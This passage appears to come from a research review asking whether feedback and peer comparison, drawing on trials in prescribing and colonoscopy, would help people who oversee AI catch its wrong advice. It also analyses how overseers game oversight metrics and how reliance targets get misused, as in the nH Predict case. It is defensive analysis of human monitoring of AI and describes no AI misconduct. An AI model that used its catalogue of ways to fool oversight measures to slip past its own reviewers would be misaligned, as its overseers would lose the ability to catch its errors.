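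Over two months, 2.6% of eligible patients received a statin in the usual-care group, 6.7% with the list alone and 8.0% with the list and the comparison. After adjustment, the rate was 5.8 percentage points higher than usual care with the list and the comparison (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 13.5), and 4.1 points higher with the list alone (−0.8 to 13.1). Only the first difference was statistically significant, but this does not establish that the comparison added to the list's effect, because the two estimates are only 1.7 points apart and their intervals overlap almost completely. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of peer comparison. Encouragingly, eight of the 32 physicians with the comparison signed prescriptions through the system, compared with two of the 32 without it.

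A much larger trial in British Columbia had a similar result. In *Pragmatic randomised trial assessing the impact of peer comparison and therapeutic recommendations*, Carney, Maclure and colleagues divided 5,073 family physicians into three groups. They wanted physicians to treat simple urinary infections first with nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that few local bacteria were resistant to. One group received a short educational summary and a report comparing each physician's choices with the provincial average. Another received only the summary, and the third received nothing until six months later.

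The summary and personal report together raised the use of nitrofurantoin by 4.8 percentage points, and the summary alone raised it by 3.3. The 1.5 points added by the report were not statistically significant. Even together, the two led to only 8.7 more patients on the recommended drug per 100 physicians in six months. The trial compared physicians with the average physician. Cochrane's analysis suggests that this kind of comparison has little effect, so a comparison with the best performers might have added more.

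Setting the trials side by side by what the feedback group had and the controls lacked makes the pattern clearer.

| Trial | What only the feedback group received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rural China | Guidelines, training, materials for parents, monthly reviews, reasons from the highest prescribers | 29 points |
| Ontario, 2022 | Personal figures, comparison with the median and lowest quarter, advice, official signatures | 5% fewer prescriptions |
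| Boston and Los Angeles | Monthly emails with personal figures and a comparison with the best | 5.2 points |
| Pennsylvania, against the list alone | Personal figures and a tiered comparison in one email | 1.7 points, not isolated by the design |
| British Columbia, against the summary alone | One personal report with a comparison with the average | 1.5 points, not significant |

The effects are not on the same scale, since the Ontario figure is a relative reduction and equals only about 0.3 prescriptions per 100 visits. But the trials that changed the least besides the feedback had smaller effects, and 1 to 5 points is a reasonable guess at what personal figures and a comparison contribute when people already have good advice. That range includes any effect that people's own figures would have without the comparison. Most of these trials also concern a choice between known options. Feedback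 may have a different effect on tasks that require noticing something easy to miss, such as a colonoscopy.

### The effect of being observed

People may also change because they know that someone is measuring them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A physician who receives a letter from a health authority containing their own figures can tell that someone collected them. If the control group doesn't know it is being measured, the trial's estimate of the feedback's effect also includes the effect of being observed.

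The trials differed in whether the controls knew they were being monitored. Those in Boston and Los Angeles knew, so the 5.2-point difference there excludes at least some of the effect of monitoring. In Pennsylvania, the usual-care group did not know that a trial was taking place. Patel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that recipients of real feedback will also feel observed, so the trial measured what a health system would get. That is a fair argument for the programme as a whole, but it leaves unclear whether the feedback itself or the feeling of being observed caused the improvement. The comparison between the two groups that received the list is less affected by this problem, because both knew that someone was looking at their prescribing, and it also showed the smallest effect.

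The controls in Ontario had received a letter a month earlier that let them opt out, but they heard nothing after that. Some of the 5% reduction could therefore have come from prescribers learning that the province's chief medical officer had their prescribing figures.

A trial could separate the two effects by telling one group that their work is being measured, but giving them no results, and sending another group the full comparison. None of the trials described here did this. If a programme is scaled back, improvement that came from learning what good practice looks like could last for some time without further reports, while improvement that came from feeling observed will probably last only as long as people believe someone is still looking.

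## Whether the results carry over to catching AI errors

No published trial appears to have tested whether overseers change their behaviour after seeing how often they accept wrong AI advice compared with their colleagues. Anyone proposing such a programme has to rely on indirect evidence from the prescribing trials, from studies of feedback in other jobs where people must notice something easy to miss, and from experiments in which people learned only about their own accuracy or reliance.

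Even simple feedback is uncommon in research on people working with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. Only ten told any participants the right answers during the task, and none varied this feedback experimentally. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, which gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise a judgment after an AI recommendation, still lists feedback on people's own accuracy and the AI's as future work.

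Two experiments come fairly close to testing whether peer comparison helps people catch AI errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gave people a second opinion from peers on the same case, alongside the AI's advice. Overreliance fell, but people also relied on the AI less when it was right. This suggests that information from peers can easily change how much people trust an AI without improving their sense of when to trust it. The other experiment, a trial of behavioral nudges with AI-trained physicians, showed them the model's accuracy but not their own record of following it.

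### How oversight differs from prescribing

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold already has enough information to see that it is unnecessary. After getting a letter about such prescriptions, the doctor therefore knows exactly what to stop doing. An overseer who learns that they accepted 9 wrong recommendations out of 20 has no such rule to follow, because the next wrong recommendation may look just like the correct ones. This should make feedback considerably less effective. Showing people the cases they missed, as PERFORMS does for mammogram readers, should recover some of the lost effect, at least if the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake.

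Most prescribers in the antibiotic trials could also improve simply by prescribing less, whereas people overseeing an AI can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and feedback lowers the share of wrong advice that an overseer accepts from 50% to 40%. The overseer then catches two more errors. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting two more of the 980 correct recommendations, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points, cancels the gain. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the overseer can reject about 20 more correct recommendations before the programme does net harm.

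This means that a given change in behaviour will do less good, not that overseers will respond less than prescribers did. They may even respond more, because becoming more suspicious of everything is easy.

Prescribing is also a choice, whereas noticing an error is partly a skill. Someone can look harder at every scan and still miss the tumour. *How to Make Feedback More Effective?*, a study of a pilot feedback report for endoscopists, raises the same concern that a procedural skill may be harder to change than prescribing or test ordering. How much this weakens feedback depends on the error. It matters less when a user approves a dangerous command without reading it, because reading the command is a choice.

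Family doctors also see coughs and colds often, so they can practise a new prescribing habit at once and soon see the result in their figures. By contrast, if an AI errs in 2% of cases, 49 out of 50 careful checks will find nothing wrong. Each of those checks takes time and looks unnecessary in hindsight, so the effect of a feedback report will probably fade faster than it does in prescribing. Seeded errors make mistakes more frequent, but only while the organisation keeps planting them.

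Baseline performance gives more reason for optimism. Cochrane found larger effects where people had been performing badly. In several experiments, overseers let through most of the AI's errors, so they had much more room to improve than the practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

### Finding polyps during a colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a useful test case because it depends on noticing polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist looks for them with a camera passed through the bowel and usually isn't alerted after missing one. *Assessment of the impact of power business intelligence on adenoma detection rate* cites a study of adenomas, one of the kinds of polyp that lead to cancer, in which the risk of cancer after colonoscopy was 3% lower for each one-percentage-point increase in the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma.

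Catlow, Sharp and colleagues (2024), in *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection*, report an English trial called NED-APRIQOT, with 541 endoscopists at 36 National Health Service centres. The researchers randomly assigned 19 centres to receive feedback and 17 to carry on as usual. From November 2020 to July 2021, endoscopists at the feedback centres received a monthly email with the number of polyps they had found per 100 procedures, adjusted for the patient's age, sex and reason for the procedure. A coloured chart compared this number with a minimum standard, which a quarter of endoscopists had failed to reach before the trial, and a target that only the top quarter had reached. The email also included an action plan based on the recipient's habits. It might recommend spending longer withdrawing the camera, which is when endoscopists look for polyps,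 or giving more patients hyoscine butylbromide, a drug that relaxes the bowel.

| Result during the nine months | Feedback centres | Control centres | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps per 100 procedures, adjusted (main measure) | 107.4 | 98.3 | 7% (−1% to 14%) |
| Polyps per 100 procedures, unadjusted | 130.3 | 114.9 | 10% (1% to 20%) |
| Procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp | 48.1% | 43.8% | 10% (4% to 16%) |
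| Use of the drug | 38.9% | 27.6% | Significantly higher |
| Withdrawal time | 4.9 minutes | 5.4 minutes | Not significant |

The emails probably improved detection a little, but the trial did not establish this on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Endoscopists used the drug more, which requires only a decision, but they did not spend longer looking during withdrawal. Catlow and colleagues suggest that longer withdrawal is hard to fit into a crowded schedule and depends partly on assistants, whom the emails advised endoscopists to ask to time it. Many of the recorded times were the endoscopists' own estimates, so the comparison is rough. Still, the same people received both recommendations in the same emails and followed the easier one, although the evidence that the drug improves detection is limited.

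It is unclear whether the gains lasted after the emails stopped, though the researchers conclude that they did not. In the following three months, the feedback group's adjusted polyp count was 9% higher than the controls', a slightly larger gap than during the trial. The difference wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −6% to 23%), partly because three months produced much less data. The later comparison also did not account for the feedback group's lead of about 6% before the trial. The true effect in those months could have been close to zero or about as large as during the trial. Use of the drug stayed higher in the feedback group, at 40.8% against 28.7%.

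The trial may have understated what feedback can do. The volunteers were already good, finding 103 polyps per 100 procedures at the start, compared with 79.5 for colleagues at the same centres who did not take part. The controls knew they were being measured, and 11% of those who answered a later questionnaire said that this had influenced their work. Only a third of the recipients visited the website with further training material. Those who did found more polyps than those who didn't (118 against 102 per 100 procedures), though keen endoscopists may be more likely both to visit a website and to find polyps. A few people also admitted to gaming the measure (see the next section).

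In an earlier trial in Ontario, Canada, Tinmouth, Sutradhar and colleagues (2021) assigned 417 endoscopists to receive a single feedback report and 416 to receive nothing, as described in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of an Endoscopist Audit and Feedback Report*. Okafor and Ladabaum (2022), in their commentary on the trial, *The Pursuit of Excellence in Colonoscopy*, write that the report covered nine indicators and placed each endoscopist in the top, middle or bottom tier. Over the next year, the rate at which endoscopists removed polyps rose by 7% with the report and 5% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

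The result for low performers was better. Among endoscopists who had removed polyps in fewer than 25% of procedures, the rate rose from 17.9% to 23.8% with the report and from 19.4% to 23.3% without it. The adjusted difference was significant. But low scorers can improve without feedback, as the controls did by almost four points, and the two groups finished only half a point apart. The report seems to have added about two points in this subgroup, and the increase in adenomas found was not significant. Okafor and Ladabaum also caution that nobody has reliably shown that such gains last.

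For people who don't know what to look for, teaching may do more than a report. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* compared 17 endoscopists trained to find serrated polyps, which are often subtle, with 100 untrained colleagues. The improvement was large and lasting, as the title indicates, but the researchers excluded 11 endoscopists who had missed a training session, so those who remained may have been the most committed. An email can prompt action within a unit but cannot replace it. For *Using audit and feedback to improve colonic polyp detection*, Catlow (2022) interviewed 19 endoscopists before the English trial and concluded that detection depended on coaching, how the team behaved and whether the head of the unit dealt with poor performance.

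### Breast screening and airport security

The colonoscopy evidence covers noticing problems but not noticing rare ones, because endoscopists in the English trial found polyps in nearly half of their procedures. Mammogram readers search for something much rarer. Those in the UK already receive feedback through PERFORMS, but taking part is compulsory, so there is no group without feedback to compare them with. Recalls fell after the scheme added cases focused on false alarms, but this is only modest support for feedback on missed errors. A reader can reduce recalls by calling back fewer women, whereas finding more cancers requires seeing something that was previously missed.

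Airports already run something close to a seeded-error programme. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately after each bag whether they spotted them. This makes a very rare event common enough to measure and practise on. But immediate feedback differs from a monthly comparison with colleagues, so an improvement among airport screeners would be better evidence of the value of immediate correction than of peer comparison.

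### Telling people about their own accuracy or reliance

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of immediate correction when the adviser is an AI. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The chatbot was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others.

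| | Persuaded by the chatbot that had been right | Persuaded by the chatbot that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who were given the correct answers learned to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong after only a few conversations, while people who weren't given them did not learn to distrust it. This is strong evidence that overseers need to hear about errors from someone else. But participants learned how far to trust the chatbot in general, not how to recognise a bad argument. In the first experiment, a chatbot that had been right four times in a row could still persuade people to accept a false answer on the fifth question.

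Most AI systems used at work are usually right. If staff learned the correct answer after every case, they would mainly learn that agreeing with the AI works, and overreliance could rise. A report on seeded errors draws attention to the AI's failures instead, but it could lead staff to rely on the AI too little.

Berger and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern when they compared studies with and without feedback. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, people using AI did clearly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that baseline, by 0.30 standard deviations. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones were wrong. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the comparison used overall performance,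 which can improve even if overreliance doesn't fall.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested the effect of giving people feedback on their own judgment. In its final experiment, 117 people predicted whether someone's income was high or low, with suggestions from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Beforehand, about half of them made 20 practice predictions, learned the correct answers and saw whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. This group later rejected correct advice less often than the others, but accepted wrong advice about as often. When the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, they made more errors than people without feedback. They had learned to go with the AI when it was more confident than they were, and with their own answer otherwise, which helps only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The extra practice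 could also explain some of the benefit, since it improved their predictions before they saw any advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* seems to show that feedback can do harm. In the 2023 experiment, 249 participants answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. Halfway through, some participants did four practice questions and were shown the correct answers and an explanation of any mistake. Overall, their reliance and accuracy did not change significantly. But among those who had underestimated their own score in the first round, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and they abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice much more often. Those who had overestimated their score improved from 46% to 51% and resisted wrong advice better, though these gains were not significant under the study's stricter threshold.

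Much of this pattern could be luck. Each round had only six questions, and people who happen to score well are more likely to have underestimated their performance. Their scores tend to fall in the next round, while low scores tend to rise, with or without feedback. Each round also included only two pieces of wrong advice, far too few to measure one person's overreliance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit, and its design is poorly suited to evaluating a feedback programme.

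The clearest change in reliance came from warnings about the person's own behaviour. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants flew a simulated drone over a road and decided at each stop whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. When a storm began, the drone's accuracy dropped from 90% to 50%, well below what people could achieve by looking themselves. If someone kept choosing the drone, the software displayed a warning that this might not be a good idea.

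During the storm, participants who could receive this warning inspected 63% of stops themselves, compared with 22% of those who received none, even though everyone could see an indicator of the drone's reliability. They also became better at telling which roads had potholes. Their accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants because they hadn't got far enough in time.

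The software that issued these warnings had information about when the drone had become unreliable, an advantage few workplaces can match. The warnings also arrived within seconds, while a monthly report would have to change a habit. The experiment did not test whether people checked too much once the weather improved, so it provides little evidence about underreliance.

### How much improvement to expect

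Whether the results carry over depends on why people accept wrong advice. Some could have caught the error but did not check, while others checked and did not see it. In the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, about half of the cancers they missed with the AI were ones they could have found without it, which gives a rough idea of how common each reason is. Lack of effort may not explain all of that half, because an AI that flags nothing may also influence where people look.

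When people could catch an AI's errors by checking, oversight is fairly similar to prescribing, because in both cases they know what to do and can decide to do it. Showing prescribers their own figures and a comparison with peers seems to produce a gain of 1 to 5 percentage points, which is a reasonable guess for oversight too. The gain could be larger where nearly every error gets through, as nearly every dangerous command did in Anthropic's experiment. It will probably last only as long as the feedback does, because checking is tedious and rarely finds anything.

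Peer comparison alone should do almost nothing about AI errors that people cannot see. A radiologist who is told that others catch more cancers does not learn what those cancers look like. Training also has limits, since wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, so an organisation may have to improve the AI or add a second reader.

A simple test can help distinguish overseers who don't check carefully enough from those who can't spot the errors. A supervisor can show an overseer some of the AI errors they missed, mixed with cases where the AI was right, and explain that about half of the recommendations are wrong. If the overseer now finds the errors, they probably hadn't been checking carefully enough. If they still can't, they need teaching or a better tool.

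For a group with both problems in equal measure, it is sensible to expect about half of the prescribing effect, or 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The colonoscopy results could justify a higher figure. If an overseer who catches half of all AI errors caught 7% to 10% more, as the English endoscopists did with polyps, their catch rate would rise by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. But those endoscopists also received action plans, and polyps are far more common than the errors of a good AI.

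If an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a gain of 0.5 to 2.5 points means catching one more error in every 2,000 to 10,000 cases. That could make an email well worth sending in cancer screening, where each reader handles thousands of scans a year. It would be hard to justify for routine customer messages, especially if staff also started rejecting good drafts.

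## How the measures get gamed or misused

Feedback will probably improve oversight by a few percentage points at most, and overseers can change their figures by that much without catching any more errors. Ivers and Foy use "gaming" to mean manipulating data so that a target appears to have been met. They also warn of tunnel vision, in which people improve whatever the programme measures but neglect something more important. For example, if last month's seeded errors were all wrong doses, an overseer might search every draft for wrong doses and stop checking whether the letter is going to the right patient.

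### Looking better without reviewing better

Every measure discussed so far has an easy way to improve it that does nothing for the quality of review.

| Measure | What an overseer could do | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Reject recommendations that don't matter | Rejections rise only in low-stakes cases, and the overseer often accepts the same thing minutes later |
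| Share of drafts edited | Change the greeting or swap a synonym | More drafts have edits, but names, numbers and doses stay the same |
| Review time | Leave the case open and do something else | Long spells without scrolling, two cases open at once, or daily totals longer than the shift |
| First judgment | Look at the AI's answer, or ask another AI, before entering one | First judgments match the AI unusually often, even when it is wrong |
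| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | Reject anything that might be a test | The correct-advice rejection rate rises too |
| Result on seeded errors | Learn to recognise the planted cases | The overseer catches recycled errors but misses new ones of the same kind |
| Any rate based on cases handled | Pass hard cases to colleagues | Transfers are mostly difficult cases, and colleagues' results get worse |

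Passing hard cases to a colleague can change both people's figures a great deal. In an earlier example, overseers accepted 20% of obvious AI errors and 60% of subtle ones. Someone who gets ten of each will accept 8 of the 20 on average, or 40%. If they hand the ten subtle ones to a colleague who also has ten of each, they will accept 2 of 10, or 20%, and the colleague will accept 14 of 30, or 47%. The first person will look much better than the second, though they are equally skilled. An organisation can't simply forbid transfers, because asking someone better qualified to look at a hard case is often right.

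An overseer who copies the AI's answer as their first judgment hides their overreliance completely. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the overseer's honest first judgments repeated about 5 of its mistakes, while a copier's would repeat all 50. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated for a copier, because there are no cases where their first judgment was right and the AI was wrong. The software can hide the advice until the overseer has entered an answer, but it can't stop them from asking a different chatbot.

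Seeded errors become easier to recognise with each round. The department may reuse a scan, format the planted advice slightly differently from real advice, or run its tests in the first week of every quarter, and colleagues tell each other about the tests. Suppose an overseer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors but only 3 of 10 natural errors found by blind review. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 600 times, but the natural errors may have been harder to catch. Comparing catch rates for new and reused seeded errors is a fairer check of whether the overseer recognises the tests.

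Most of these signs can also have innocent explanations, so they are good reasons to ask a question and poor grounds for an accusation.

### What endoscopists described

Catlow's interviews with 19 endoscopists at six National Health Service centres, held before the English trial of monthly polyp emails, give an idea of how gaming develops among professionals. The endoscopists received feedback at least every six months on how long they took to withdraw the camera, how often they completed the examination, and how many polyps they found and removed, next to figures for their centre and the whole country.

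Duncan, Ivers and Grimshaw's commentary on the interviews, *Channelling the force of audit and feedback*, sorts the harms into direct and indirect ones. Direct harm came from doing something to a patient for the sake of the score. Interviewees described endoscopists who continued an examination despite the patient's discomfort, or who removed polyps unnecessarily. Indirect harm came from people who "fudged" records or filled them in inaccurately to appear to meet a target.

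The two kinds of harm need different remedies. An auditor can find a false record by comparing it with other evidence. But the record of an unnecessary polyp removal would contain nothing false, because the endoscopist did remove a polyp. Similarly, an AI overseer who rejects sound advice to look independent leaves an accurate log of a bad decision.

The feedback also led to problems other than gaming. Some endoscopists saw no reason to improve if they matched their local colleagues, even when they were below the national minimum. Duncan and colleagues explain that a report with two comparators lets people choose the more comfortable one. Other interviewees became anxious about their performance, which could distract them during the procedure and make them less likely to complete it.

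In these accounts, people usually gamed the measure to improve a score or hit a target within reach. Fear of sanctions, which the next section covers, is probably another motive. The choice of measure also mattered. Duncan and colleagues cite earlier warnings that feedback on withdrawal time is likely to encourage gaming rather than more careful inspection of the bowel. Measuring AI oversight by review time has the same flaw.

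Nineteen interviews can show what kinds of gaming people think of, but not how common any of it is. The endoscopists were candid, perhaps because they saw the interviewer as a sympathetic colleague, but they rarely described their own misconduct and instead attributed it to unnamed others. Duncan and colleagues point out that people's beliefs about what others do may exaggerate the harm. However, a few people in the later trial admitted to gaming the measure themselves. The interviews were also designed to look for harm, so they can't show whether feedback does more harm than good.

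### Changing the diagnosis instead of the prescription

Doctors who get feedback on their antibiotic prescribing can improve their figures by changing the diagnoses they record, which is called diagnosis shifting. Many programmes count prescriptions only for illnesses that don't need antibiotics. A doctor who still wants to prescribe for one of these illnesses can record sinusitis or pneumonia instead, and the prescription no longer counts as inappropriate.

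Doctors can lower their recorded prescribing rate by relabelling a few diagnoses. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with colds and bronchitis and prescribes antibiotics to 20 of them. If the doctor relabels six of the 20 as having sinusitis, the recorded rate falls to 14 of 94, or 14.9%. That drop of about five points is as large as the whole effect of peer comparison in the Boston and Los Angeles trial, though no patient's treatment has changed. The trial's main measure covered only visits with certain diagnoses, so relabelling could in principle explain some of its effect. The same is true of the large fall among children with colds in rural China.

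Changing the recorded diagnosis can't lower a count of all antibiotics prescribed. The letters to doctors in England and Ontario reduced that total, and in Ontario the reduction also appeared in pharmacy records. Some of these doctors may have changed their diagnoses as well, but the letters did reduce actual prescribing, which makes it more plausible that the emails in Boston and Los Angeles did too.

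People who oversee AI can do something similar when they fill in the field that determines whether a case counts. An employee who approves a bad recommendation might mark it "not applicable" or "accepted with changes" and so remove it from the figures. As in medicine, the sign is that one category shrinks and a neighbouring one grows while the total stays the same.

### Leaderboards and quotas for using AI

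The best data on gaming measures of AI use come from a company that wanted its staff to use AI more. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device maker that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the quota and fined them about 2% of monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly.

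The quota did get people to try the assistant. In April, 31.2% of employees used it for the first time, as did another 9.1% in May. But Gong and colleagues could read every query, and many were padding. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged at the end of each month. About 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The true share of padding was probably higher, because the researchers counted only exact matches as repeats and counted pointless questions about work as genuine.

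Headquarters halved the quota in July after complaints that it was too demanding. It announced the change in an informal memo, so some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues used this uneven rollout to compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by 29 per person per month, and about 90% of the reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. The number of useful queries did not change significantly. But the gaming continued, as the cluster of employees at 200 moved to 100.

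Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7% under the lower quota. If a pointless query takes two minutes, 29 of them take about an hour, or less than 1% of a month's work, so the time saved can hardly explain the whole increase. Gong and colleagues found no sign that sales in the switching branches were already trending differently, but the branches chose when to switch, so other differences between branches may have contributed.

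American technology companies had a similar experience with leaderboards, though the evidence comes from press reports and gives little indication of how many people took part. These rankings usually counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies pay for. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend", according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article that relays American reporting. Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. That user may have been padding the total or running many AI agents for work, and the token count doesn't show which. The leaderboard closed two days after it became public.

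Amazon also had a ranking, and Huxiu reports that employees soon learned to climb it by running useless tasks. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Amazon had scrapped the ranking, while Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their staff's AI use. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) attributes the retreat to costs that rose without a matching gain in productivity. Closing a leaderboard may not end the habit. WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) reports that at the end of October Amazon was still warning workers not to pad their AI use to look productive.

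These companies measured how much people used AI, not how well they reviewed its output, so the size of the effect may not carry over to measures of review quality. Padding a query count is also much easier than faking a good result on a seeded test. But the fine at the Chinese company was small and Meta's leaderboard began as one employee's project, so it doesn't take much pressure for people to start gaming a measure.

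### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Managers can also misuse a reliance measure by rewarding deference. The best-known allegation is against naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that manages care for people leaving hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility for rehabilitation.

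The health news service STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the target applied to 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

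For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave little room for judgment. A nurse's judgment adds most when a patient recovers faster or more slowly than the algorithm projected, but acting on it in those cases could make the nurse miss the target. The target would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, because when staff end a stay on the projected day, the recorded length matches the projection.

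UnitedHealth disputes that the nH Predict algorithm makes coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve further care but can't refuse it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. The company maintains that these physicians make every decision to deny coverage and do so without relying on nH Predict. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool a guide for planning care and the lawsuit meritless.

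Even on this account, the algorithm could influence who loses coverage. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, and that at each review they either approve more days or refer the case to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection would have a reason to refer the patient when the projected days run out. The physician could then decide the case without looking at the algorithm.

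Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. His family paid for nearly a year of care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims continue, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

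The current dispute about evidence bears directly on reliance measures. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which requires the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over rates filed with regulators. The court has not yet decided the central allegation, that nH Predict replaced clinicians' judgment.

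Widely shared posts misreport a statistic from the lawsuit as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter explains that 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is very weak evidence about the other 99.8%. An organisation would make the same mistake if it estimated its AI's error rate from the recommendations that overseers chose to dispute.

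### Which countermeasures work

Pairing two measures that move in opposite directions stops people from improving their score by rejecting advice indiscriminately. One simple version takes the percentage of wrong recommendations that an overseer rejects and subtracts the percentage of correct ones they reject. Reviewer A, who rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 1% of the correct advice in the first example, scores 79. Reviewer B, who rejected 10% and 5%, scores 5. If B rejects another 50 correct recommendations, B's acceptance rate falls from 95% to 90%, which looks like an improvement, but the paired score falls to zero. Someone who rejects advice at random also scores about zero, however much they reject.

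Pairing requires a longer test, because the test has to include plenty of correct advice. An overseer who needlessly rejects 5% of correct recommendations has a 36% chance of rejecting none out of 20, but less than a 1% chance of rejecting none out of 100. Pairing also doesn't stop people from scoring close to 100 by recognising which errors were seeded, or from passing hard cases to colleagues.

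The obvious way to keep staff from recognising planted errors is to make them realistic. The most realistic ones are the AI's own past mistakes, which a department can collect through blind second review, though a good AI makes so few that each new set takes hundreds of reviews. Using one set for the whole staff reduces the number of reviews needed, but the first people tested can warn the rest. Giving each person different errors prevents this but again makes the test harder for some people than for others. A department that wants to report excellent oversight can also plant errors that are very easy to catch, so someone outside the department should choose them.

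Random audits can find false records, and Duncan and colleagues recommend building checks on the data into the feedback system. If an overseer has falsified 10% of their records, an audit of 20 randomly chosen cases has an 88% chance of including at least one false record. If 1% are false, the chance is 18%. Auditing 20 cases for each of 200 overseers means 4,000 cases a round, so most organisations would have to audit a few people at a time and rely on the threat of an audit to deter the rest. An audit will also miss gaming that leaves an accurate record, such as a needless rejection or a copied first judgment, unless the auditor also judges the decision itself.

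Hiding the running total takes almost no effort. The assistant at the Chinese company showed employees how many queries they had submitted that month, so they knew exactly when they could stop. An overseer who doesn't know how many seeded errors have come up, or how many they have missed, can't aim for a result just inside the limit. But they will see their figures at the end of the period and can still change their behaviour in the next one.

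Keeping the figures separate from pay removes the strongest reason to game them, but not the only one. The endoscopists described gaming under routine feedback, and Meta's leaderboard offered only titles. The separation also deprives managers of an easy way to put pressure on someone who keeps letting errors through, and it is hard to maintain. Huxiu reports that 26 former Meta employees have sued over layoffs in which they allege the company counted their AI use without pausing the count during sick or parental leave. UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but those documents would not show how it judged the coordinators who referred cases to them. A promise not to use the figures for pay or discipline therefore has to cover everyone who can influence the decision.

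None of these measures protects overseers from managers who want them to agree with the AI. Anyone who can see individual acceptance rates can set a high or low target for them, and a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to set a high one. The safest course is not to report individual acceptance rates at all.

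## Chilling effects on AI use and on the people measured

Fear of the figures leads some people to game them, but it can also harm the work and wellbeing of honest overseers. They may reject correct advice to look independent-minded, avoid the AI whenever they have a choice, or work as before but become unhappy, exhausted or unwilling to admit mistakes. Needless rejections raise the correct-advice rejection rate, so they can be detected where that rate is measured. Avoidance is harder to detect, because someone who never looks at the AI's advice can't accept or reject it. No measure of reliance captures morale or candour.

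### How much overcaution cancels the benefit

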